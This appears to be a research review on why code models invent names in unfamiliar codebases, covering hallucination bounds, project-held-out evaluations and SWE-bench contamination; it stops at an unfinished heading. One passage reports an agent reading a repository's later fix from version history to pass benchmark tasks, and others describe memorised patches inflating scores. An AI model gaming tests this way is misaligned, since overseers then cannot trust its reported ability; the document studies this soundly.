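# Reliability of code models on unfamiliar codebases: generalisation failures and invented names

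## Theory: why a model guesses when it does not know a name

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or describes program code. Code models learn mostly from public projects, and developers then use them on unfamiliar codebases, whose code, names or tasks were absent from the training data or rare in it. There a model may write an invented name, which it uses as if it referred to a real function, package or file although nothing of that name exists.

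Programmers can call a function whatever they like, and most of the names they choose are rare. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, found 11.6 million different words among the 2.43 billion tokens (single words or symbols) in 13,362 public Java projects. Of the different words, 83% occurred ten times or fewer and 25% occurred exactly once. In a separate set of test projects, 42% of the different words were new. Early neural models could handle only a short word list, and 79% of the different words in the test projects were missing from a list of the 75,000 most common.

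The count includes comments and text strings as well as identifiers (the names of variables, functions, classes and the like), but comments account for little of the long tail. Without comments and whitespace, 10.8 million words remained and 38% of the test vocabulary was still new. A more serious limit is that the study counted occurrences, not projects. A name that occurs eight times may belong to one project or to eight, so it is likely that many names belong to a single project, but the study did not measure how many.

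Most of the new names are new combinations of existing words. When Karampatsis and colleagues split names at capitals and underscores, so that `getUserName` became three words, the vocabulary fell to 1.27 million and the share of the test vocabulary that was unseen in training fell to 8%. They then cut words into frequent fragments, a method called byte-pair encoding. About 10,000 fragments were enough to form every name in the test projects. Models with a fixed word list had to print a placeholder for any word not on the list. A model that works in fragments can spell any name a project might contain, but it can also spell `fetch_account_record` for a project that has no such function.

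Names that are rare across all projects are often common inside one. A plain n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it, misses this, as *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) explains, because it learns only regularities of the whole corpus. In 2014 Tu, Su and Devanbu added a cache of recent local text. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) gives their formula:

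P(t | h, cache) = λ · P_ngram(t | h) + (1 − λ) · P_cache(t | h)

Here t is the next token, h the tokens before it, and λ the weight on the global model. *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* (Hellendoorn and Devanbu, 2017) extended the idea to several levels of locality and reported that n-gram models adapted this way could beat the neural models of the time.

Karampatsis and colleagues later compared these designs on Java, after training on 107 projects and letting each model learn from a test project as it went. The plain n-gram model ranked the correct identifier first 17% of the time. A cache raised that to 40%, and a cache with nested levels raised it to 50%. Their own largest neural network, trained on the full corpus, needed 2.40 bits per token to predict code from projects it had never seen and 1.23 bits once it could adapt to them (fewer bits mean better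 prediction). Current code models are far larger than these systems and often have some of the project's files in the prompt. However, the counts describe the code that people write, and they show that much of what a model needs to know about names is local.

### One guess, two failures

In an invented example, 300 of the 1,000 projects in a training set name their user-lookup function `get_user`, and the other 700 each use a name no other project uses. A code model must then call the lookup function in a new project without seeing any of that project's files. If the new project resembles the old ones, `get_user` has a 30% chance of being right, far higher than any other name. It is therefore the best guess, but it will be wrong 70% of the time.

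That guess is generic and would suit hundreds of projects. In seven cases out of ten it is also an invented reference, because the project defines no function of that name. A researcher who scores output for blandness and another who checks whether references resolve could therefore both be counting the same token.

If the model samples names in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most likely one, its output looks more specific but is wrong more often. It writes `get_user` 30% of the time and a rarer name otherwise. Since a rare name almost never matches the one this project chose, the model is right in only about 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3).

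In real work, the other names in a project can make guessing easier than it is in this example. A project that already contains `fetch_order` and `fetch_invoice` probably has a `fetch_user`, and a model that sees the first two can guess correctly much more than 30% of the time.

### From names seen once to a lower bound

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the 70% from the training data alone. The chance that the next sample will be something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of samples, which here is 700 / 1,000. This works because, if each project is removed in turn, 700 of them have a name that does not occur among the remaining 999.

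This estimate divides by the number of samples, whereas the 25% reported by Karampatsis and colleagues is a share of 11.6 million vocabulary words. A quarter of those words is 2.9 million, or about 0.12% of the 2.43 billion tokens. That would be the chance that the next token is a new word if tokens arrived independently, but a new project introduces its whole private vocabulary at once and then repeats it. The project is therefore the natural sample for studying what an unfamiliar project calls its functions. The 70% is invented, and no published count by project supports it.

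Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the estimate into a lower bound on error. Their subject is the arbitrary fact, one that no rule lets you work out, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability turn up with that probability, on average, in the kind of text it learned from. In its simplest form the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

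H ≥ M − C − 300 · T/W − 7/√n

- H is the hallucination rate, the rate at which the model generates false statements of this kind.
- M is the Good-Turing number: the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n.
- C is the miscalibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.
- T is the number of true facts, and W the number of similar statements that are false.
- n is the number of training documents.

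The proof starts from the fact that a calibrated model gives the facts it has never seen about as much total probability as they have in the world. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. This happens even if the training data contain no errors. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is at most M, so the bound cannot be much higher in general.

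In the example, with M = 0.70, perfect calibration and a negligible third term, the bound for 1,000 projects is 0.70 − 0.22, or 48%. For a million projects in the same proportions, it would be 69%. The bound applies only to names that no project uses, so it excludes `get_user`, which 300 projects define. The call still fails for a developer in project 1,001.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) narrowed this gap by adding prompts, so that an answer can be wrong for one question and right for another, and by allowing "I don't know" as a valid answer. The paper uses the model as a classifier that labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least twice its misclassification rate, minus two terms that are small when wrong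 answers far outnumber right ones and the model is close to calibrated. For arbitrary facts, the lower bound on the error rate is again roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage in which it learns from a large body of text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

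These numbers do not predict how any real system will behave. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied the relation empirically and found that the weights on its terms varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They limited themselves to the qualitative link between rare facts, calibration and hallucination. The bound also depends on the assumption that unseen facts are, on average, equally probable. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption the error term grows with the size of the corpus, until the bound gives no information.

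### Why guessing survives later training

The theory above does not make invented names inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated models, and developers train models further after pretraining, which reduces hallucination and usually makes the models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. A code model could likewise say that it does not know the name of a project's lookup function.

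They attribute models' frequent guessing to the way people score them. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess of `get_user` earns 0.3 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, so a guess with any chance of success beats abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real issues in software repositories (the stored files and history of a project) and accepts a patch if it passes the unit tests. A patch that fails because it calls a function that does not exist scores zero, the same as a blank, so the scoring neither rewards nor penalises the invented name.

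Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so guessing `get_user` now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Abstaining is better for any threshold above 0.3.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested four then-frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. As a remedy for hallucination, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a team that selects models by accuracy would have dropped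 it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, and would have done better by never answering.

The experiment is good evidence that the usual scoring can penalise a useful remedy, but it is weaker evidence about code because SimpleQA tests trivia. It also did not measure how much of a model's readiness to guess comes from benchmark pressure. A coding agent is a code model that can also search files, run commands and edit a repository over many steps. Unlike a trivia contestant, it can search the repository before it writes the call. According to the 2025 paper, search does not remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess when the search finds nothing. A detector might at least be able to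 use the low probability of such a guess as a warning sign.

### How far the bound reaches into code

Kalai and Vempala use lunches and article titles as examples, and the later papers use birthdays. Applying the bound to identifiers is an inference, and its strength depends on who owns the name. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines the "facts of the world" that code can get wrong as existing libraries, APIs (the functions, classes and parameters that a library offers to other code) and context supplied by the user. This definition is sensible for counting errors, but it groups together cases that differ under the theory.

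Project-owned names, which a project defines in its own code, fit the theory best because they are numerous, many are probably confined to one repository, and they often cannot be deduced from outside the project. They are not wholly arbitrary, though, since conventions make some names much more likely than others, as with `get_user` in the example. Kalai and Vempala concede that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild systematic component, so a model that learns a project's conventions should hallucinate less than the bound suggests. However, Kalai and Vempala also expect more hallucination when prompts come from a different distribution than the training data, as prompts from an unfamiliar codebase generally do.

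The functions of a popular library, by contrast, occur thousands of times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that recur. They make this claim about references to books and articles, which models nevertheless often invented, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. If code models invent functions or packages where the real ones are well documented, the rarity of the names does not explain it.

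The bound does not apply when the project's names are in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for errors about a text in the prompt, since one could check each statement against the text and discard the false ones. This check is unusually easy for code, because a program can look up most names in the repository and reject those that no file defines. An invented name in this setting is a failure to find or use information, and experiments that supply the names can test for it directly. Such failures also happen with simpler material. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a poor model for the task, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted the letters reliably.

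Much practical work lies between these cases. A coding agent may have the whole repository on disk but only four files in its prompt. If the lookup function is in a fifth file, the model can only guess its name unless the agent opens that file. A wrong guess could be attributed either to missing knowledge or to the agent's failure to search. Experimenters cannot separate the two by counting invented names unless they also record which files the agent opened.

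## Models tested on projects held out of their training data

Researchers who train a model can make sure a project is unfamiliar to the model by keeping it out of the training data. The earliest controlled evidence on unfamiliar code came from such experiments, most of them published between 2018 and 2024. Their absolute scores are out of date because the models were far smaller than today's, and some of the completion models discussed below took up about 50 megabytes. However, these experiments separate training code from test code more cleanly than outside researchers can with current commercial models.

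There are two main ways to divide a collection of code into training and test sets. A random split assigns individual functions or files to the sets at random, so one project can supply both training and test examples. A split by project puts all of a project's code in the same set. In these studies, an unfamiliar codebase is a project in the test set of a split by project.

### Why random splits flatter a model

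LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, compared random splits with splits by project on code summarisation, the task of describing a function in a sentence. They took 2.1 million Java methods and their comments from more than 28,000 projects, made four splits of each kind and trained the same network on each. They scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short word sequences that a generated sentence shares with the developer's own. The network averaged 23.02 on random splits and 17.41 on splits by project. Its best score on a split by project was 18.28, so an unlucky choice of projects is unlikely to explain the gap.

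Methods from the same project tend to share vocabulary and code patterns. A random split can even put one version of an overloaded method in the training data and another in the test data. The two versions have the same name and do much the same thing but take different parameters.

*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi et al., 2021) added an intermediate case, a split by class, which keeps each class's methods together but allows classes from one project to appear in both the training and test sets. The best of the five models scored 25.17 BLEU when the data was split by method, 17.96 by class and 6.66 by project, although the training sets were nearly the same size. Training on methods from the same class therefore accounts for part of the gap, and training on other classes from the same project accounts for more. The share of words outside the vocabulary also rose, from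 34% to 49%, as expected if many names are local. Human annotation would be needed to tell whether a low-scoring comment was generic or false.

Copied files inflate scores further. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for near-duplicates in ten datasets by comparing the identifiers and literal values in each pair of files. A model can score well on a test file by memory if it trained on a near-copy. Allamanis writes the effect of repeats on an average score as

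measured score = (1 − d) · s + d · β

Here d is the share of samples that are repeats, s is the average score with each distinct sample counted once, and β is the average score on the repeats.

To measure the effect of duplicated files, Allamanis trained a small language model on JavaScript files without removing duplicates, then tested it with and without the files that had near-copies in the training set. Accuracy over all tokens was 55.1% with the copies and 49.1% without them. Accuracy on identifiers was 17.7% with the copies and 8.6% without them, so the copies roughly doubled it. Allamanis estimated that about 24% of test files in this corpus would have a near-copy in training. If those files held 24% of the identifiers, the model must have predicted about 46% of the identifiers in them correctly. The copies also inflated accuracy more for larger networks, which Allamanis attributes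 to their spare capacity for memorising.

Splitting by project removes only some of the duplication between training and test data, because developers also copy files between projects. In one large Java dataset, 24.1% of test files had a near-copy in the training data under a random split and 8.9% under a split by project. So a study that splits by project without removing duplicates probably still overstates how well its model handles new code.

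### Names as shortcuts

In *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what a model relies on when it does well on projects it was trained on but badly on others. They trained CodeBERT, an early code model, for type inference (predicting a variable's type) and vulnerability detection (deciding whether a function has a security flaw).

Some researchers attribute the weaker results on unseen projects to project-specific tokens, such as the names developers give to variables and functions. Suppose most of the flawed functions in one project handle a variable called `pkt_buf`. A model can learn to treat that name as a sign of a flaw, and it will be right about many other functions in the same project. The name doesn't help in a project that never uses it, and it can mislead the model in one that uses it for something harmless.

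Li and colleagues measure this with the Cond-Idf score, which is high for a token that often occurs with a particular answer but is otherwise rare. The model's behaviour correlated strongly with the score. Their correction, batch partition regularisation, adds a training constraint based on logical relations between samples, which pushes the model towards evidence that does not depend on one project's names. Such a constraint can make a model less sensitive to names, but the model still needs better evidence to use instead.

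*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* tested the role of names more directly by renaming identifiers. The 2026 study trained simple classifiers on the video software FFmpeg and tested whether they could find flaws in QEMU, which emulates computers. Their PR-AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks flawed functions above sound ones, was about 0.64 on a random split and 0.42 to 0.44 across projects. Renaming lowered the random-split scores by about 0.1 but raised the cross-project scores by 0.01 to 0.03.

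This is what one would expect if names help inside a project and mislead outside it. However, on the random split, renaming hurt a classifier that used only code metrics nearly as much as it hurt the classifiers that read the tokens. The renaming may therefore have changed other properties of the code, such as its length. Experiments on rewritten repositories have since found that current coding agents also depend on names.

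### A detector that ignores names

*Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Gao and Le, 2024) presents DeepDFA, a detector that does not read the names of variables and functions as text. It works on a graph of the order in which a function's statements can run, and describes each assignment by the library call, data type, constant and operator involved. A neural network passes this information along the graph to approximate which assignments can reach which statements. For example, a program has a bug if a null pointer reaches a statement that dereferences it, whatever the pointer is called.

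They compared DeepDFA with LineVul and UniXcoder, two models that read code as text, on 188,636 C and C++ functions, of which about 6% were labelled vulnerable. A detector that called every function safe would be 94% accurate on such data, so they used F1 instead:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall (R) is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. F1 is high only if both are high. The scores below are out of 100, and those for unseen projects are averages over five random selections of projects.

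| Model | F1, random split | F1, unseen projects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 84.03 | 71.37 | 12.7 |
| UniXcoder | 86.30 | 76.72 | 9.6 |
| DeepDFA | 70.49 | 68.58 | 1.9 |
| DeepDFA with UniXcoder | 89.85 | 78.07 | 11.8 |

DeepDFA lost the least on unseen projects but still scored below both text models there, so the text models must have learned something that transfers. The combination of DeepDFA and UniXcoder scored highest on unseen projects despite losing almost 12 points. Steenhoek and colleagues believe DeepDFA lost less because it does not rely on names. The comparison cannot establish this, since DeepDFA also differs from the text models in size and design.

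A second test used 17 buggy programs and 5 repaired ones from a collection that developers had checked by hand. LineVul and UniXcoder flagged none of the 22. DeepDFA flagged an average of 8.7 of the buggy programs (51%), but also 2 of the repaired ones (40%), which is only weak evidence that it can distinguish buggy programs from repaired ones.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) found a similar drop in Java, using about 30,600 methods from more than 700 projects. UniXcoder's F1 fell from 44.6 on a random split to 29.8 on unseen projects, and CodeBERT's fell from 42.2 to zero because it classified every method as safe. Yet CodeBERT ranked the methods about as well as UniXcoder did, with a PR-AUC of 0.347 against 0.346. CodeBERT's F1 fell largely because its cut-off no longer suited the new projects, so F1 alone can exaggerate how much worse a model has become at telling vulnerable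 methods from safe ones.

### Calls to unseen libraries

*Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment closest to the problem of invented names. The researchers trained models to complete API calls in Python. When a developer types `array1.`, the model ranks the functions that could follow. The researchers took the training data from 2,700 popular repositories but held out all completions for the jax, horovod and pyspark libraries.

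One design chose from a fixed list of names that were common in training. The other ranked the names valid at that point in the code, as listed by a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Both were scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right name comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on.

| Method | jax | horovod | pyspark |
|---|---|---|---|
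| Fixed list of names | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Analyser's list, ranked by a model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Analyser's list, in random order | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The fixed-list model, which could not produce a name it had never seen, did worse than a random ordering of the valid names. The other model read names in fragments and ranked candidates supplied by the analyser, so it could not invent a name. It scored 0.79 on familiar libraries and kept part of its skill on the new ones, though on pyspark it was only slightly better than chance. Current code models can produce names they have never seen, including invented ones, but the result still shows how much a list of valid names can help when the library is new.

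Svyatkovskiy and colleagues also deployed a model of the second type in Microsoft's Visual Studio editors. The right name was among its top five suggestions about 90% of the time in the laboratory, but only about 70% in use. They suspect the gap arose because developers' code differed from the public code in the training data, and because half-written code differs from finished code. The laboratory figure came from a random split by file, which may also have contributed.

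### Which split suits which use

A split by project is not always the more realistic test. A company can retrain a model on its own repositories every few months, and its developers then use the model on projects it partly knows. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, matched three set-ups to three uses:

- The mixed-project set-up is a random split. It suits a developer who has commented half of a project and wants a model to fill in the rest.
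- The cross-project set-up is a split by project. It suits a project that has no comments to learn from.
- The time-segmented set-up trains on older code and tests on newer code, and the two can come from the same project. It suits a developer who installs a model and uses it on new code until the next update.

Of 18 earlier papers that they reviewed, 15 used the mixed-project set-up, 4 used the cross-project one and none split by time.

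Nie and colleagues compared each pair of set-ups on the test examples they had in common, whereas most comparisons of splits test each model on different examples. They kept the training sets the same size and removed exact duplicates. In one task, a model had to name a Java method from its body. Code2Vec retrieves a name from the training data, while Code2Seq builds one from parts of words. Code2Vec scored higher than Code2Seq with mixed-project training (F1 of 57.9 against 46.5) but lower with cross-project training on the same test methods (16.7 against 33.0). A team that chose between them using a random, mixed-project split would have picked the worse one for an unfamiliar codebase. Code2Vec also scored higher in the time-segmented set-up, because a project's new methods often have names similar to its old ones.

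Shi and colleagues concluded instead that the ranking of models stays basically unchanged across different kinds of split, though their scores include a partial exception. Rencos, a model that looks up similar code in the training set, beat a simpler network called Astattgru by 23.81 to 21.73 BLEU on a dataset split by method. When they split the same dataset by project, the two models were nearly equal, at 15.47 and 15.58. The studies are compatible if rankings change only when one model relies more than the others on finding a close match in its training data.

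### Why the design rarely works for current models

In these experiments, researchers choose which projects the model is trained on, so they do not have to infer which ones are unfamiliar. This is fully true only for models trained from scratch. CodeBERT and UniXcoder had already been trained on public code before researchers trained them to find vulnerabilities, and the split between training and test projects applied only to this later training.

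A drop in performance on held-out projects also does not show what was unfamiliar to the model. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) notes that training and test examples in a random split share projects, time periods and recurring kinds of fixes. Its test set therefore has separate groups for withheld repositories, such as PostgreSQL, and withheld kinds of fixes.

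Outside researchers cannot hold projects out of the training data for most current models. Developers rarely disclose that data, which covers most public code, and training a comparable model without chosen repositories would be far too expensive for most research groups. Even when a public benchmark is split by project, its test projects may have been in the model's pretraining data.

Dates offer a partial substitute for holding projects out of the training data. Szolnoki and Antal compared the publication date of each vulnerability in their time-based test set with each model's training cut-off. For GPT-4o, 12% of the 12,139 test methods belonged to vulnerabilities published before the cut-off. For Claude Sonnet 4, whose training data run to March 2025, the share was 59%, and it can only rise for models with later cut-offs.

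On a sample of 200 methods, three of the four strongest commercial and open models scored higher on the later vulnerabilities than on the whole sample, so there was no clear sign that memorised answers had helped them. However, the vulnerabilities were dated by when they were reported, and the flawed methods may have been public for years before that. A model could therefore already know the codebase even if the question about it was new.

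## Benchmarks built from new, private or purpose-written tasks

Researchers who cannot choose a model's training data can still choose which tasks to test it on. Most recent benchmarks for coding agents either follow SWE-bench or try to correct its faults. SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The web framework Django supplies 850 of them (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In each task, a coding agent must resolve a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request.

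OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every task in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that a project had already fixed. The benchmark's builders took the repository from before the fix and kept the tests that accompanied it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Others pass on both and show whether a patch has broken something else. The agent does not see the tests, and its patch succeeds only if all of them pass.

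Some of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure in announcements of new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated that 5–10% of its tasks were still faulty. The tasks are also fairly small. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

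The issues, fixes and tests are all on public websites where model developers collect training data, so an agent may pass a task because its model has memorised the fix. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data.

### What models remember

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models for memorisation by withholding the repository. They gave each model only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference patch (the project's own fix). Some issues mention the path, so they also scored the models on only the issues with no file path or import statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest models, with the score on this subset in brackets.

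| Source of the issues | o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 (70) | 73 (66) |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69 (63) | 71 (65) |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 59 (50) | 56 (47) |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55 (47) | 56 (42) |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both the individual tasks and the 12 projects, but their figures are stronger evidence for memory of the tasks. o3's accuracy at guessing the right file was 17 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on SWE-bench Verified, and only another 4 points lower on other popular projects. Reviewers chose clear issues for Verified, which might make the file easier to guess. However, o3 also scored 10 points higher on the rest of SWE-bench, which nobody had selected for clarity, than on the newer issues.

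The 59% on newer issues probably owes a good deal to legitimate knowledge of the projects. A model that knows how Django is organised can work out that a bug in username checks is in `validators.py`, but it would have no such knowledge of a private project.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also occurred in the fixed code. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

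In another test, models received only the lines before a change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks. This figure may overstate how much the model had memorised, because a passage can be a single line that the model could guess from its context.

### Tests that expect an unstated name

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functions that the issue did not mention. Because OpenAI audited only tasks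 that o3 often failed, the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show type hints. The project's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. An agent can therefore solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. The name is close to what Kalai and Vempala call an arbitrary fact, and the surest way to know it is to have seen the fix.

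Memory can raise an agent's score even when the agent could solve the problem without it. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task, over 15 turns and with varied prompts. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5's prompt contained the answers, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks were affected. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues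 (2026) used human judges and found that each model they tested could recall parts of the patch or tests for more than 18% of Verified tasks.

Recent scores also suggest that models can pass faulty tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. That is equivalent to 475 of the 500 tasks, but at most 418 are free of the faults that OpenAI found, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses, since `get_annotation` is a conventional name, but memory very likely played a part.

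OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built it from larger code changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. People rewrote the issues, listed the requirements and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests use. The best pass rate (the share of tasks solved on a single attempt) on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

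OpenAI then audited those tasks too, and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher flagged 200 (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). Some tests still required unstated details, which can lower scores, while others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, which can raise them.

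### What each remedy controls

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets three conditions for treating a pass on a benchmark task as evidence of ability. The task must resemble the intended work, the agent must not have had access to the solution before or during the task, and the tests must reject incorrect code. Benchmark builders have tried several ways to keep solutions out of the training data, but only using private code also makes the codebase unfamiliar to the model.

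| Remedy | Examples | Has the model seen the fix? | Has it seen the codebase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model | SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live | No, if the cut-off date is right | Probably |
| Private code | Commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Newly written tasks | DeepSWE, ExpertCrowd-SWE | No, until someone publishes it | Probably |

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live add new issues over time, so researchers can test a model on issues newer than its training data. This requires a reliable training cut-off date. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) set the cut-off for a set of programming-contest problems at 30 days after the latest documented training cut-off among the main models. Asking the models for their cut-off dates did not work, because a DeepSeek model gave July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 on different occasions.

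The commercial part of SWE-Bench Pro has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI obtained from startups. Neither the fixes nor the surrounding code were public, so these tasks are the closest match here to work in an unfamiliar codebase, but outsiders cannot inspect them. For the public tasks, Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They expected the licences to discourage model developers from training on the code. OpenAI still found some contamination in the public tasks, but it was much rarer than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

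*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 original tasks in 91 repositories. Its builders wrote behavioural tests for each task instead of reusing a project's own tests. No project had merged the changes the tasks require, so a model could not have learned them from the project's history.

Newly written tasks also prevent an agent from looking up the project's own fix, because none exists. Morph reports that in March 2026 a user of the agent program mini-swe-agent found that the SWE-Bench Pro environments contained each project's full version history, including the later fix. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. An agent can pass this way without having memorised the fix, so a later training cut-off would not prevent it.

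### The public-private gap

If familiarity helps, a model should pass more public tasks than private ones. The public-private gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

G = P_public − P_private

The two runs need the same limits on time and cost and the same harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. The latest pairs of public and private scores with a matching harness come from SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives the public scores, and Morph copied the private ones from Scale's leaderboard in September 2026. All four models below ran in mini-swe-agent. The scores are percentages with 95% margins of error, and the margins on the gaps are calculated from those.

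| Model | Public | Private | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

For GPT-5.4, G = 59.1 − 43.4 = 15.7 points, about 27% of its public pass rate. The two sets contain different tasks, so the margins combine as √(3.56² + 6.03²) ≈ 7.0, and the gap probably lies between 9 and 23 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the data are compatible with no gap. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's developer reported a score of 89.9% on the public tasks, but the model had no private score when Morph checked in September.

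Comparing runs with different limits can make the gap between public and private scores look much larger. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones, a gap of 33.6 points. But in a public run limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, it scored 17.6%. If the private run had similar limits, the gap was 8.5 points. This seems likely, because Scale Labs compares Claude Opus 4.1's private score with its score from a public run under those limits.

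Even when public and private tasks are fairly paired, the difference in scores reflects more than unfamiliarity. The private tasks may be harder, or more of them may be broken, since OpenAI's audit covered only the public ones. A general difference in difficulty does not easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.4 by 7 points on public code and led it by almost 4 on private code. GPT-5.4 may have relied more on memory, but it may also be weaker in the languages and kinds of program that startups use. The private samples are also small, so chance could account for much of the reversal.

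Arjmandi also tested models on 179 tasks from four private codebases owned by one company, and on 77 recent contest problems. In a first pass over all 256 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 58.2%. There is no matching set of public tasks, so these results can't be used to measure a gap between performance on public and private code.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE
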